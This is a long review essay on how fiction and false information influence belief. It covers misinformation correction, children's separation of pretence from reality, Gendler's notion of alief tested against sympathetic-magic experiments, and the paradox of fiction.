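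The content of the correction matters too. In Walter and Murphy's analysis, rebuttals had more than twice the effect of warnings given in advance (.38 against .16), and appeals to coherence, which help people make sense of events without the false claim, had the largest effect of the three (.55). Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation, and worse after a delay or when people had encountered the misinformation repeatedly. The causal-gap and retrieval explanations both predict most of these results. The trust explanation best fits the finding that corrections work better when they come from the original source, because a source has little reason to admit a mistake it did not make.

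Although stories are good at changing beliefs, Ecker and colleagues found that corrections written as stories worked no better than plain ones in three experiments with 2,279 people. In one report, readers first read that an arsonist had started a wildfire. The plain correction explained that a rotten power pole had fallen, while the story version followed a fire chief as he inspected the scene and discovered the pole. The data were 12 to 18 times as likely if the two versions worked equally well as if they didn't. Both versions greatly reduced readers' reliance on the arson explanation, perhaps mostly because both gave the real cause of the fire. The story format also made no difference for common myths, such as the belief that stress causes stomach ulcers, or for more controversial claims.

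Researchers who deceive people in experiments usually debrief them afterward by telling them what was false. *Debriefing works* (Greene and Murphy, 2023) followed up the study in which a made-up story about a contact-tracing app made people slightly less willing to download it. At the end of that study, the researchers showed participants the two fake stories again, explained that they had invented both, and gave some true information about each topic. When 1,547 participants returned a week later, the rate at which they claimed to remember the invented events had fallen from 12% to 7.25%.

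That comparison makes debriefing look more effective against false memories than it was. The later figure combines stories participants had already seen with two they were seeing for the first time. Averaged across the four stories, the false-memory rate was about 9.4% for those the debriefing had covered and 4.9% for the new ones. The low rate for new stories suggests that people had become more suspicious of anything the researchers showed them. The researchers also debriefed everyone, because they did not want to leave anyone misinformed during a pandemic, so some of the decline could be ordinary forgetting.

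Debriefing seems to have changed beliefs more than memories. Participants first rated the truth of the fake stories at 28.9 out of 100 on average, and a week later they rated the ones they had seen at 18.9. Many still remembered an event they no longer believed had happened. The researchers also found no sign of a sleeper effect on what people planned to do. But the story about the app was harder to correct, and 11.5% of participants said they both remembered and believed it even after a second debriefing.

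### From retracted reports to fiction

Green and Donahue tested whether people also hold on to what they learned from a whole story after finding out that it was false. In *Persistence of belief change in the face of deception* (2011), they randomly assigned 160 people to four conditions. One group read a narrative as fiction. Two others read it as fact and then learned that it was inaccurate, one because of an honest mistake and the other because the author had meant to deceive them. The fourth was a control group.

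Readers who learned of the deception thought much less of the author, but they kept the beliefs they had formed from the story and their opinions of its characters. Green and Donahue asked them to circle passages that seemed false, as in the earlier research on transportation, and concluded that readers had tried to correct for the false information but failed.

Some of these readers may not have been making a mistake. A person who reads about a stabbing in a mall and concludes that malls need more guards may still think so after learning that the stabbing never happened, because the story made her consider a danger that she finds plausible on reflection. In the warehouse case, by contrast, the retraction removes the only evidence of paint.

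The continued influence effect is also an imperfect model of leakage from fiction. A retracted report was first offered as true, so readers had good reason to believe it and use it to understand what happened next. After the retraction, they have to discard the belief and revise that understanding. Readers of a novel know from the start that its characters and events are not offered as true, so they have nothing to take back. People's difficulty in discarding a belief they once held for good reasons doesn't show that they would struggle to avoid forming one.

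The sentence about the Atlantic fits neither pattern, since a reader may well take it as true but no one retracts it. Readers of the warehouse reports, by contrast, learn exactly which claim was wrong. The causal-gap explanation doesn't account for errors like the one about the Atlantic, because nothing in a sailor's story depends on which ocean is the largest. Failed retrieval could explain both effects.

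The two kinds of experiment also measure different things. The warehouse fire is invented and the questions are about the reports, so a student who blames gas cylinders for the explosions has misunderstood a story but has not acquired a false belief about any real building. Writing "Atlantic" on a general-knowledge test, however, is giving a wrong answer about the world.

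## Whether young children keep pretence apart from reality

Almost everyone in the experiments so far was an adult with years of practice at telling fact from fiction. If people have to learn this, leakage should be worst in small children, who pretend for much of the day and know little that could contradict what they imagine. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought young children constantly confused what was in their minds with what was outside them. Later researchers found that children were much better at telling the two apart than he believed, though with some puzzling lapses.

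### What three-year-olds can tell apart

Children can follow the logic of a pretend game from about the age of two. Nichols and Stich, in *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, describe a tea party that Alan Leslie used to test this. Each child pretended to fill two toy cups, and the experimenter then turned one upside down, shook it and put it back. When asked which cup was empty, two-year-olds pointed to the one that had been turned over, though neither had ever contained anything. Nichols and Stich suggest that the mind stores pretend ideas separately from beliefs but uses the same mechanisms to reason about both. Children would therefore infer that tipping a cup empties it, whether the tea is pretend or real.

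By about three, children can also say what is real. If someone pretends that a sponge is a truck, they know it is really a sponge. In 1986, Henry Wellman and David Estes told three- to five-year-olds about a boy who had a cookie and another who was only thinking about one, then asked whether each boy could see his cookie, or eat it the next day. Most of the children were consistently right. When they sorted things as real or not real, they were correct 88% of the time. Smyth (2001) reports in *Interview with Alison Bourchier* that three-year-olds understand that they and other people can see and touch a real thing, and that it goes on existing when nobody is thinking about it.

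Young children do worse when asked whether reality will match what they have imagined. Woolley and Wellman asked three-year-olds to imagine an object, such as a pencil, inside an empty box, and about half then said they would find one there, though some may have thought the question was about the game. Woolley and a co-author later gave children one box with a real sock in it and another with an imaginary sock. When someone came in needing a sock, almost all the children handed over the real one. Even then, three-year-olds were more likely than older children to say the other box really had a sock in it.

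Children are also less sure about fairies and monsters than about cookies. In *Do monsters dream?* (Sharon and Woolley, 2004), children sorted figures such as Michael Jordan, Santa Claus and a fairy into trays for "real", "pretend" and "not sure". Only a third of their choices were correct, but 21% were "not sure", which suggests that many of their other answers may have been hesitant too. The four- and five-year-olds did treat the groups differently, more often saying that the figures they had called real slept or ate dinner with their families.

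Children believe in Santa Claus because adults tell them he exists, so their belief isn't a failure to keep pretence apart from reality. These children are in much the same position as the participants who heard from a relative that they had once got lost in a mall.

### The creature in the box

In 1991, Paul Harris and four colleagues published experiments that seemed to show a more serious lapse. They first asked four- and six-year-olds about real cups, imaginary cups and imaginary creatures such as a flying witch. The children answered correctly 86% to 90% of the time when asked whether these were real and whether other people could see them.

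*Emotion Regulation in Dyadic Pretend Play* (Galyer, 2003) describes the second and third experiments. In the second, children imagined frightening things, such as a witch chasing them, and half said they felt afraid even though they knew the things they imagined were not real. In the third, children pretended that one black box held a puppy and another a monster. They could put a finger into each box or poke it with a stick. Most chose the puppy's box first, and some were wary of the monster's. However, nobody had shown these children that the boxes were empty, so a little caution was reasonable.

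In the fourth experiment, the children saw that both boxes were empty. Half then imagined a rabbit in one of the boxes, and half imagined a monster. The experimenter left the room while a camera recorded them. Four children begged the experimenter not to go because they were scared, though three had said a few minutes earlier that the monster was not real. Children who explored the boxes went to the one with the imaginary creature sooner and more often than to the other. Afterward, some said they had wondered whether the creature was inside. Harris and his colleagues concluded that children know the difference between fantasy and reality but feel tempted to believe in what they have imagined.

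The children were as likely to approach the monster's box as the rabbit's, which fits this conclusion badly. A child who half believes there is a monster in a box has a reason to stay away from it, although a few children might have looked to reassure themselves.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a child would look into a box she knows is empty, and each leads to a different prediction.

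| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| She thinks imagining something can make it real | She will say so when asked why she looked |
| Having the creature in mind makes it seem more likely to be there | A picture of the creature will have the same effect |
| She is still playing | She will lose interest when the game ends |
| She is curious about the box | She will open boxes in which nobody has imagined anything |

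Carl Johnson and Harris tested the first two explanations in 1994 with four- and six-year-olds, who imagined either a fairy or an ice-cream cone in one of two empty boxes. When asked, 84% said they were just pretending. The experimenter then left for two minutes, and again the children opened the box with the imagined contents sooner and more often. In interviews afterward, few suggested that imagining had created anything. Johnson and Harris therefore preferred the second explanation, which relies on the finding that people judge an event more likely when it comes to mind easily. They also distinguished "sceptical" children, who dismissed such thoughts and tended to leave the boxes alone, from "credulous" ones, who admitted wondering and sometimes appealed to magic.

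Woolley objected that children who have just done something odd may feel they have to explain it, and the game gives them an easy explanation. Opening the box is also weak evidence of belief because a child has nothing to lose by looking. A child left waiting for two minutes might look even if they thought the chance of finding ice cream was one in a hundred. The same problem affects a study by Eugene Subbotsky, who told four- to six-year-olds a story about a box that turned pictures into objects when someone said magic words. Most denied that this could really happen, but when he left them alone with a similar box, 90% tried the words.

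Golomb and Galasso (1995), in *Make-Believe and Reality*, argued that the children Harris tested were still playing, because nobody had told them the game was over. They repeated the procedure with 19 four-year-olds, but ended the game clearly, offered other toys and stayed in the room. Very few children went to the boxes. In their second study, 75 three- and four-year-olds played pretend games about a nice or nasty creature in a box. Galyer reports that 38% of the four-year-olds investigated the creature's box during the game, compared with 13% after it ended. When the creature was a monster, some children hid behind the experimenter or clutched her skirt. Others changed the monster, for example by deciding that it had no teeth, so they presumably knew they were making it up.

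These results don't show that the end of the game caused the difference. The toys gave the children something better to do, and children may be less willing to open boxes or try out magical ideas while an adult is watching.

*Individual and developmental differences in children's understanding of the fantasy‐reality distinction* (Bourchier and Davis, 2000) compared pretending with a task that involved no pretence. Children aged four to seven either imagined animals in boxes or put pictures of animals in them. They treated the boxes much the same way in both cases. This favors the second explanation over the third, although the boxes with pictures contained something to look at. More of the older children than the younger opened boxes when left alone, the opposite of what we would expect if opening them were a sign of immaturity.

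In their second experiment, Bourchier and Davis also left children alone with the boxes before the task began, when nobody had yet said what might be inside. Most children opened them, and the age difference disappeared. Curiosity therefore explains much of the behavior that Harris took as a sign of temptation. It could even explain why his participants preferred the creature's box, since a box an adult has just talked about is more interesting than one nobody has mentioned.

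Children's reasons for looking may also change with age. The Society for Research in Child Development describes a study in which an experimenter made a surprising claim about an object and then left children alone with it. Most children tested the claim, whatever their age. The researchers suggested that younger children might have tested it because they believed it and wanted to see the surprise, while older children might have tested it because they doubted it.

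Galyer's own experiments are further evidence of curiosity. Thirty children aged four and five played a pretend game with a covered box, which held a pretend monster in one session and a pretend kitten in another. They tried to open the kitten's box about as often as the monster's (61% and 57%). Two children refused to put a hand into either box, but both did so later when Galyer asked them to tidy up. In a second study, with 60 children, more of them interrupted the game to check the box when they were uncertain about what was in it. In the first study, however, 40% of the children went on pretending that there was a monster while they tidied the box away.

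None of this explains the four frightened children. Tomita, Kosaka and colleagues (2003), in *The Influences of the Situational Actuality, Recognition of Real Existence*, ran a Japanese version of the experiment and asked children about their beliefs and feelings. The children's answers about the box were related to whether they thought the monster existed, but their behaviour when alone was related to how they felt. Thinking about a monster may be unpleasant enough to keep a child away from a box that she knows is empty.

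Nichols and Stich quote an exchange between two four-year-olds. A girl proposed pretending that a monster was coming, and a boy refused because it was "too scary". His refusal suggests that he expected the game to frighten him but knew he could keep the monster away by not pretending.

The box experiments are therefore weak evidence that young children confuse pretence with reality. Some children probably do think a creature is slightly more likely to be in a box after they imagine it there. But adults who imagined Jimmy Carter winning an election also thought he was more likely to win, so the effect is not unique to children.

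### False facts that only older children repeated

Children need to know that someone made a story up before they can discount it. Corriveau and colleagues (2009) describe interviews in which Arthur Applebee asked children about characters such as Cinderella's ugly sisters. He concluded that six-year-olds often think stories are about real people, who are out of reach only because they live far away or lived long ago. If so, many young children don't know that the stories they hear are fiction, and we might expect them to absorb more false facts from stories than older children do.

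In a study by Fazio and Marsh, children in their first years of school listened to stories that contained both true and false facts, then answered general-knowledge questions. Children of every age answered more questions correctly after hearing the right answer in a story. Only the older children repeated the false answers, even though they were better than the younger ones at remembering where they had heard things.

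This is a problem for the idea that children should outgrow leakage as they learn what fiction is. It is also a problem for the view that people repeat errors because they lose track of the source. On that view, the children who remembered sources best should have made the fewest errors.

Defenders of the source-loss view can reply that children must remember a fact to repeat it. Suppose younger children remember 10% of the false facts in a story and lose the source of 80% of those, so they repeat 8% of the false facts. Older children who remember 50% and lose the source of only 40% of those will repeat 20%. Losing the source could still be a cause of every error, but in this example errors become more common with age only because older children remember more facts.

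Fazio and Marsh give a similar explanation. A true fact in a story often reminds a child of something they half know, and this kind of remembering is easy at any age. The child has to form a new memory of a false fact, which older children are better at. The same difference would explain why people with early Alzheimer's disease still benefited from the well-known facts in the stories that Marsh and colleagues gave them.

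A listener who repeats few of a story's errors is not necessarily good at separating fiction from fact, because she may have taken in very little of the story.

Younger children may also have absorbed something that the questions missed, because they had to produce the answers themselves. Vanderbilt University's *Study shows that repeated statements are more often judged to be true* (2020) describes a later experiment by Fazio in which five-year-olds, ten-year-olds and adults judged whether statements were true. Hearing a statement beforehand made all three groups more likely to accept it, by a similar amount, even when they knew enough to reject it. Fazio thinks that children have learned by the age of five that repeated statements are usually true. The statements did not come from stories, so this is only indirect evidence about fiction, but it suggests that a five-year-old who could not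 produce a false answer might still accept it if someone offered it.

Other kinds of false memory also become more common with age, depending on the task. In one common test, people study words such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", and many later remember seeing "sleep", which was not on the list. Wimmer and Howe note that such errors increase with age, while errors that come from another person's misleading suggestions decrease. Psychologists long thought that children only grew less prone to memory errors, and according to Brainerd, Reyna and Ceci (2008), expert witnesses in court have relied heavily on that pattern.

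Older children seem to form more false memories from lists of related words because they make more connections between words. *Explaining developmental reversals in false memory* (2007) reports an experiment in which 6-, 10- and 14-year-olds studied lists of words. False memories of the same missing words became more common with age when the listed words were related in meaning, and less common when they were not.

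Stories can supply connections that young children would not make by themselves. In *Story contexts increase susceptibility to the DRM illusion in 5-year-olds*, Dewhurst, Pursglove and Lewis (2007) gave related words to children aged 5, 8 and 11, either as lists or within stories that emphasized what the words had in common. The five-year-olds made fewer memory errors than the older children with the lists, but they made more errors when the words came in stories. Fazio and Marsh's stories stated false facts outright, so children had only to remember them. In both cases, though, children make more errors as they get better at a useful skill, whether connecting related words or remembering what a story said.

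### What children carry over from stories and games

Much of what children could learn from pretending is true. Their own games usually resemble ordinary life, and an adult who pretends that a rock is a shark and that leaves are the fish it eats is also showing a child what sharks eat. In two studies by Shelbie Sutherland and Ori Friedman, preschoolers met a puppet called a "nerp", which pretended to enjoy a cherry and dislike a carrot. The experimenter then put the puppet away and showed them a photograph of a loris, an animal few children know, to see whether the children would apply what they had learned in the game to a real creature. The results suggest that children do apply some information from pretence to reality.

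Children also work out the rules of an invented world. Weisberg and Hopkins describe a study in which children aged two to four met two toy cats that greeted other animals in those animals' own language, for example by saying "ribbit" to a frog. The children tended to expect a third toy cat to do the same. They had learned a general rule from two examples, but the rule doesn't hold for real cats, so children also need to judge which facts are true only in the game.

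Preschoolers seem to judge whether what they learn from a story applies to the real world. In *Learning to Learn From Stories*, Walker, Gopnik and Ganea (2014) told 108 preschoolers stories that contained an unfamiliar cause and effect. Some of the stories were realistic and others fantastical. Children as young as three were more likely to apply what they had learned to the real world if the story's world resembled it. Similarly, Richert and Smith (2011) found that preschoolers were less likely to use the solution to a problem if they had heard it in a story about fantasy characters rather than real people.

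Adults also take fewer false facts from fantasy than from realistic fiction, so this kind of caution appears early and lasts. The information in Walker's stories was new to the children, so they could not have rejected it by comparing it with what they knew. They must have been responding to the story around it, which supports the view that people trust stories according to how much they are likely to learn from them.

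A simpler explanation is that people of any age find it easier to use what they have learned in situations that resemble the one where they learned it. A three-year-old might fail to apply a lesson from a story about dragons because nothing at home reminds her of the story, rather than because she distrusts it.

Experimenters could test the two explanations by comparing a realistic story set somewhere unfamiliar, such as an Antarctic research station, with one about a talking dog in an ordinary kitchen. Children should learn more from the Antarctic story if they respond to realism, and more from the dog story if they respond to resemblance. Researchers have not yet worked out how such features combine. Introducing a set of new studies in *How, when, and what do young children learn from fictional stories?*, Weisberg and Richert (2022) write that the field does not yet understand the full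 range of influences on what children learn from fiction.

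## Whether acting against what one knows is a leak in belief

Some children begged an experimenter not to leave them alone with an empty box, although three of them had said a few minutes earlier that the monster in it was not real. Adults also act against what they know. A glass-floored walkway that opened at the Grand Canyon in 2007 extends 70 feet from the rim, above a drop of thousands of feet. A *New York Times* reporter watched one woman cling to the side with one hand and to a security guard with the other, too frightened to move to the middle.

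Gendler's *Alief and Belief* (2008) begins with this scene. She argues that visitors must believe the walkway is safe, because nobody with the slightest doubt would step onto it. If so, something other than belief may make them tremble, or they may also believe, without realizing it, that they are in danger.

### Fudge, sugar and sympathetic magic

In *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains*, Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff (1986) tested whether Americans follow two "laws of sympathetic magic" that anthropologists had described in traditional cultures. The law of contagion holds that brief contact can permanently transfer a property from one thing to another. The law of similarity holds that an image is equivalent to what it represents, so damaging a picture could harm the person in it.

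The researchers found signs of these laws in all 50 participants. For example, people didn't want juice that had touched a dead, sterilized cockroach, or a laundered shirt that someone they disliked had worn. According to a figure quoted in Improbable Research's *Understanding Stigma with a ‘Dogfood Sandwich’* (2013), the cockroach lowered the juice's average rating by more than 100 points. Rozin's later surveys used a scale from −100 to +100. If the original study used the same scale, the drop was more than half the full range.

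To test the law of similarity, the experimenters had participants eat a square of good chocolate fudge, then offered them two more pieces of the same fudge, one shaped like a disc or muffin and the other like realistic dog feces. Participants knew that the two pieces differed only in shape but were much more reluctant to eat the feces-shaped one. Participants also threw darts less accurately at pictures of people they liked.

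In another test, participants watched an experimenter pour sugar from a commercial package into two clean bottles. They then chose which bottle to label "sugar" and which to label "sodium cyanide, poison". Most were later more reluctant to drink sugar water made with sugar from the bottle they had labeled as poison. Of these cases, this one is the closest to reading fiction, because the participants read a statement they knew was false.

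In *The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal Realism and Neglect of Negatives*, Rozin, Markwith and Ross (1990) changed the second label to "not sodium cyanide, not poison". The experimenter spooned sugar from each bottle into the cup of unsweetened Kool-Aid in front of that bottle. People were still somewhat reluctant to drink the Kool-Aid sweetened from the "not sodium cyanide" bottle, though less so than in the original experiment.

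People in these studies often laughed at themselves or almost apologized. In *Head versus heart*, Rozin, Grant and colleagues (2007) tested whether people would also spend money because of such feelings. Some participants rated how unpleasant it would be to wear a laundered sweater that a convicted murderer had worn for a day, and others said how much they would pay to avoid it. Participants also answered similar questions about a vacation apartment that a murderer, or a man dying of tuberculosis, had either stayed in or only owned. The sweater figures below come from Philadelphia jurors and the apartment figures from students.

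| Imagined object | Rated it worse than normal | Would pay to avoid it, or wanted a discount |
|---|---|---|
| Sweater a murderer wore | 83% | 34% |
| Sweater labeled "convicted murderer" | 76% | 31% |
| Apartment a murderer stayed in | 69% | 62% |
| Apartment a murderer owned but never used | 69% | 52% |
| Apartment a man with tuberculosis stayed in | 75% | 39% |
| Apartment a man with tuberculosis owned but never used | 18% | 8% |

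Fewer people reacted when the question was about money. The same pattern appeared among 32 students who answered both kinds of question about the sweaters two months apart. In 20 of their 64 pairs of answers, only one answer showed a magical reaction, and in 19 of those 20 pairs that answer was the rating. But someone can find a sweater unpleasant without thinking it worth a dollar to avoid, so asking about money may not have removed the feeling.

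### Gendler's argument for alief

Gendler argues for a new kind of mental state by ruling out familiar ones. The participants say that both bottles contain sugar, and she thinks they would bet on it and reason from it, so by the usual tests they believe it. They aren't trying to fool the experimenter or deceiving themselves, since a self-deceived person resists admitting the truth and they admit it readily. Doubt doesn't explain their behavior either, because people feel relief when a risk turns out well, and nobody whose dart hits a friend's photograph is relieved that the friend is unhurt.

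They have not forgotten the facts either. Gendler once flew to a conference without her wallet and borrowed cash from a friend. While explaining to him that she didn't have her wallet, she searched her bag for it so she could put the cash in it.

Gendler uses the "not sodium cyanide" label to rule out imagination as the explanation for people's hesitation. The label prompts them to imagine that the bottle contains no cyanide, yet they still hesitate. She adds that "not poison" and "safe to consume" can produce very different reactions even in someone who is consciously aware that they mean the same thing. She argues that imagination doesn't work like this, because anyone who imagines one while recognizing that the two mean the same has imagined both. People can also imagine almost anything at will, but they can't choose what frightens or disgusts them.

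Gendler concludes that these people "alieve" something that conflicts with their beliefs. A typical alief has three linked parts: a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act. On the walkway, these are the appearance of a cliff, fear and an urge to retreat. Something in a person's surroundings or thoughts automatically triggers the alief through associations formed by experience or evolution, sometimes without the person noticing. She thinks this also happens in other animals. In a 2007 draft of *Alief and Belief*, she wrote that alief activates behavior directly, without needing to combine with a desire.

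The philosopher H. H. Price had proposed "half-belief" for some similar cases. He described a man who steps into a muddy street to avoid walking under a ladder, but who walks under it without a qualm if he is about to miss a train. Gendler accepts this description but says that she would hesitate on a glass bridge even if her child were in danger on the other side. The survey suggests that many people's reluctance to wear a murderer's sweater is more like the man's avoidance of the ladder than Gendler's hesitation on the bridge.

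Gendler also relies on priming experiments to show how common alief is. In one, people walked more slowly to the elevator after unscrambling sentences that contained words associated with old age. She thought hundreds of studies had put the basic phenomenon beyond reasonable doubt, and she reclassified the cases she had earlier called imaginative contagion as a form of it. Because other priming results have failed to replicate, the bottle and glass-floor cases are better evidence for alief.

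### Explanations without a new state

Gregory Currie and Anna Ichino think perception, imagination, belief and desire can explain Gendler's cases, with some help from unconscious processes. Ichino (2014) also doubts that superstitions are usually beliefs, since few educated adults believe that walking under a ladder brings bad luck. On this view, seeing the drop is enough to frighten visitors to the walkway, while people who read the cyanide label may picture poison.

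The "not sodium cyanide" label is the hardest case to explain by imagination, because it gives people no reason to imagine poison. They may imagine it anyway, since it is hard to understand the label without thinking of cyanide. Their mental images could also depend on the wording, which weakens Gendler's argument about "not poison" and "safe to consume". Researchers could test this explanation on people with aphantasia. If mental images cause the reluctance, they should drink from both cups equally readily but still be afraid on the glass floor, because they can see the drop.

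Even if Gendler is right that the three parts of an alief occur together, they may not form a single state. Doggett, in *Some Questions for Tamar Szabó Gendler*, asks whether an alief is one thing, like a sheep, or a group of things, like a flock. Everyone can agree that Gendler saw the cash, felt that it should be somewhere safe and began looking for her wallet. It is less clear what we gain by treating these as one state instead of a cause and its two effects.

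Some of the cases may be just habits or reflexes. *Gendler on alief* (Nagel, 2011) describes a "murky zone" between mindless reflexes, such as a knee jerk, and deliberate action. Searching for a missing wallet looks like a habit. Dizziness on the glass floor has a physiological explanation, a mismatch between what visitors see and what they sense through their inner ears and muscles. But habit or reflex doesn't explain the cyanide experiment well, because few people have ever handled cyanide, and the label could affect only someone who knew what the word meant.

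A simple reflex doesn't explain people's reaction to the fudge well either. Simpson, Anthony and colleagues (2007), in *Food-related contextual factors substantially modify the disgust response*, thought problems with the original method had made the result hard to interpret. They showed 105 people photographs of objects, including chocolate shaped like feces, and asked how disgusting each was in general and as food. Considering the objects as food substantially changed the ratings, so people were responding to more than the shape.

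The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel says that people in such cases neither fully believe nor fully fail to believe. This makes sense if believing something means being disposed to act, feel and think in certain ways, because someone can have some of these dispositions and lack others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival approach, representationalism, in which believing something means having a mental representation with that content.

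Schwitzgebel's account works well for a man who sincerely says that all races are equal but often treats black people with suspicion, since it would be misleading to say simply that he believes in equality. It works less well for the sugar experiment. A participant who saw the sugar go into both bottles and would bet that both contain sugar seems to believe fully that neither is poisonous. If her brief reluctance means that she only partly believes it, then any twinge of irrational fear can make a belief partial.

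### Mandelbaum's case for hidden beliefs

Eric Mandelbaum, who also defended the view that people automatically believe what they understand, thinks the participants may really believe that the bottle contains poison. In *Against Alief* (2013), he argues that Gendler faces a dilemma. If an alief can represent a whole claim, such as "that bottle contains cyanide", it is hard to distinguish from an unconscious belief. If it is only a string of associations, it can't explain what people do.

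Mandelbaum's first argument for the second half of the dilemma concerns what the person reacts to. Gendler gives the alief's content as "cyanide, dangerous, avoid". Mandelbaum asks why someone with these three thoughts should avoid the bottle and not the window or the experimenter's forehead. He says the thoughts must form a claim about the bottle to explain this. He contrasts the case with a priming experiment in which holding a warm cup of coffee made people friendlier in general, not just toward the cup.

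This argument seems too quick. A dog stung by a bee learns to avoid bees, not whatever is nearby, and we can explain this without crediting the dog with a claim about bees. An association can link a reaction to a particular thing, and in the cyanide experiment that thing could be the labeled bottle.

Mandelbaum's second argument is better. Associations can't serve as premises in reasoning, but some magical reactions seem to combine with other knowledge. Fans will pay a lot for clothing a favorite celebrity has worn, but much less if it has since been washed. Washing doesn't weaken the garment's association with the star. Mandelbaum suggests that fans unconsciously think the garment contains some of the star's essence and infer that washing removes it. The evidence comes from a 2011 study by George Newman and colleagues. *Revisiting celebrity contagion and the value of objects*, by Chan, Jin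 and colleagues, sets out a plan to replicate it.

Visitors' behavior on the walkway is harder to explain by hidden beliefs. If they unconsciously believed that they were about to fall, that belief should have kept them off the glass, unless a stronger belief in its safety overrode it. Mandelbaum would then have to explain why a belief too weak to stop someone from stepping out over a canyon can still make her cling to a guard.

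Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, describes another way to avoid adding alief, which is to use the "subdoxastic" states that philosophers already recognize. These states help to produce beliefs, but people can't report them or easily combine them with their other beliefs in reasoning. They could explain the fear on the walkway, but a state that takes little part in reasoning is a poor explanation for the effect of washing a celebrity's clothes. Thompson also warns that the reasons for adding alief would justify adding many other states.

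### What leaks, and how to find out

The glass floor isn't an example of leakage, because the drop is real and nobody has told the visitors to treat it as imaginary. The false label is a better example. On Gendler's view, and on those that rely on imagination or habit, the label doesn't affect people's beliefs about the sugar and influences only their feelings and behavior. On Mandelbaum's view, the label gives them a false belief that they don't notice and would deny.

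If Mandelbaum is right, general-knowledge tests could underestimate how much fiction affects belief, because a reader who correctly names the Pacific as the largest ocean might also unconsciously believe it is the Atlantic. If Gendler is right, we can learn little about wrong answers on these tests from people's reluctance to drink from a cup, because a student who writes "Atlantic" is giving it as her answer, whereas Rozin's participants never said the sugar was poison.

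Researchers could test the two views by checking whether the reaction responds to evidence, since most theorists expect beliefs to do so, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Mandelbaum accepts that alief would deserve its own category if evidence that changed a person's beliefs left it unchanged, and only repeated experience shifted it. But he points out that beliefs can also resist evidence, as when members of a doomsday cult become more confident after the predicted date passes. Researchers should therefore use a belief nobody cares about, such as one about what is in a bottle.

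The cyanide experiment comes close to this test. Participants saw the sugar poured and knew that the labels meant nothing, but were still reluctant to drink. Beliefs usually change in response to evidence, so reluctance that persists despite such direct evidence favors Gendler's view over an explanation based on unconscious belief. The evidence would be stronger if the reluctance stayed the same after participants watched a chemist test the sugar, then faded as they drank from the cup each day.

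Research on contagion gives Mandelbaum more support. Fedotova and Rozin (2018), in *Contamination, association, or social communication*, explain that if a sweater is unpleasant because it reminds people of its previous owner, reknitting it into a scarf should help more than washing it. If people think something has passed into the wool, washing should help more. In earlier research, most people reacted to illness and disgusting substances in the second way. Cleaning did much less to remove the taint of an evil person, though it helped some people.

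The apartments show a similar difference. An apartment put off far more people if a man with tuberculosis had stayed there than if he had only owned it. Whether a murderer had stayed there or only owned it made no difference to the ratings. People may have overestimated the risk of infection from tuberculosis, which would be an ordinary mistaken belief. The reaction to the murderer looks more like an association.

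Fedotova and Rozin also asked 131 people whether they would rather hold a new copy of *Mein Kampf* or an English dictionary that Hitler had used. Ninety said that *Mein Kampf* was the stronger reminder of Hitler, and 62 of the 131 preferred to hold it. So at least 21 people chose the book that reminded them more of him, which is hard to explain by association alone. But these choices were imagined, and people may have had other reasons for them.

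A small change to the cyanide experiment could test for inference more directly. In the 1990 version, each cup stood in front of the bottle its sugar came from. Suppose the experimenter stirred in the sugar and then swapped the cups while participants watched. If participants avoided the cup now in front of the "not sodium cyanide" bottle, a simple association with the label would explain it. If they avoided the cup containing sugar from that bottle, they would be tracking where the supposed poison had gone, as someone who believed in it would.

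## Whether feeling for fictional characters is a failure

People who hesitate to drink from a cup because of a false label usually find their own reluctance silly. Few people who cry over a novel feel that way, although they know just as well that nobody has died. Philosophers call the puzzle about such feelings the paradox of fiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotional Responses to Fiction* sets it out as three claims, which in plain terms are:

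1. People have genuine emotions about fictional characters.
2. They do not believe that these characters exist.
3. People can have genuine emotions only about things they believe to exist.

Each claim seems plausible by itself, but if any two are true, the remaining one must be false.

### Radford's puzzle

The modern debate began in 1975 with *How Can We Be Moved by the Fate of Anna Karenina?*, a pair of papers in which Colin Radford posed the problem and Michael Weston replied. Radford imagined a man who tells a harrowing story about his sister, then admits that he has no sister. The listener can no longer feel upset for her. An actor who pretends to writhe in agony won't move his friends to tears either, though he might horrify them by saying that he was re-enacting the death of someone he had killed. In ordinary life, then, people seem to pity someone only if they think that person has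 suffered or might suffer, yet audiences weep for Mercutio in *Romeo and Juliet* while knowing that he is fictional.

Radford looked for exceptions in ordinary life. He found it maudlin but intelligible for a man to come close to tears at the thought of his sister dying in a plane crash, because a crash could happen. If she had cancer, he thought, it would be quite reasonable to worry about her death. It would be much stranger for the man to weep because she might have been childless, when she has six children. Radford also denied that people who cry over Anna Karenina are crying for real women in her position, since their tears are for her. He concluded that being moved by fiction "involves us in inconsistency and so incoherence". He compared such feeling to the small jump a tennis player makes to lift a shot heading into the net.

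Weston replied that a condition for pity in one setting need not apply in every setting. The listener in the bar took the story as a report, so his pity depended on its being true. Theatre audiences don't take *Romeo and Juliet* as a report, so their feelings are different. For example, nobody in the audience is ashamed of having been too cowardly to save Mercutio.

Radford's example also combines two discoveries, that the sister doesn't exist and that the man has deceived the listener. Radford admitted that someone who knew beforehand that he would hear a story might stay and be moved. Much of the effect that Radford attributed to disbelief may therefore come from being fooled.

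According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Fiction*, Radford's argument depends on the premise that people must believe in something to be moved by it. Friend (2022), in *Emotion in Fiction*, thinks this misreads him. He never stated the three claims, and he later cited phobias as a counterexample to the third. On her reading, he thought feelings about fiction were the same kind of thing as other feelings and had to meet the same standard, so it is a mistake to pity someone we know does not exist. This argument is harder to answer, because Radford could agree that emotions can occur without belief and still call them irrational.

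### Make-believe fear

Kendall Walton rejected the first claim, at least for emotions such as fear and pity. In *Fearing Fictions* (1978), he described a moviegoer named Charles who watches a green slime come towards the camera. Charles's heart races and his muscles tense, but he knows that he is in no danger. Walton compared him to a child playing a game of make-believe in which a lump of mud can be a cake. In Walton's view, Charles is afraid of the slime only within a similar game.

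As Friend points out, Walton did not deny that Charles feels a real emotion, only that it is fear. His main reason was that fear makes people want to escape, and Charles does not want to leave the cinema or call the police. Walton did not think fear required a belief in danger. He accepted that a woman with a phobia might fear a dog she knew to be harmless, because she runs away from it. By the same test, the woman who clung to a guard on the glass walkway was afraid.

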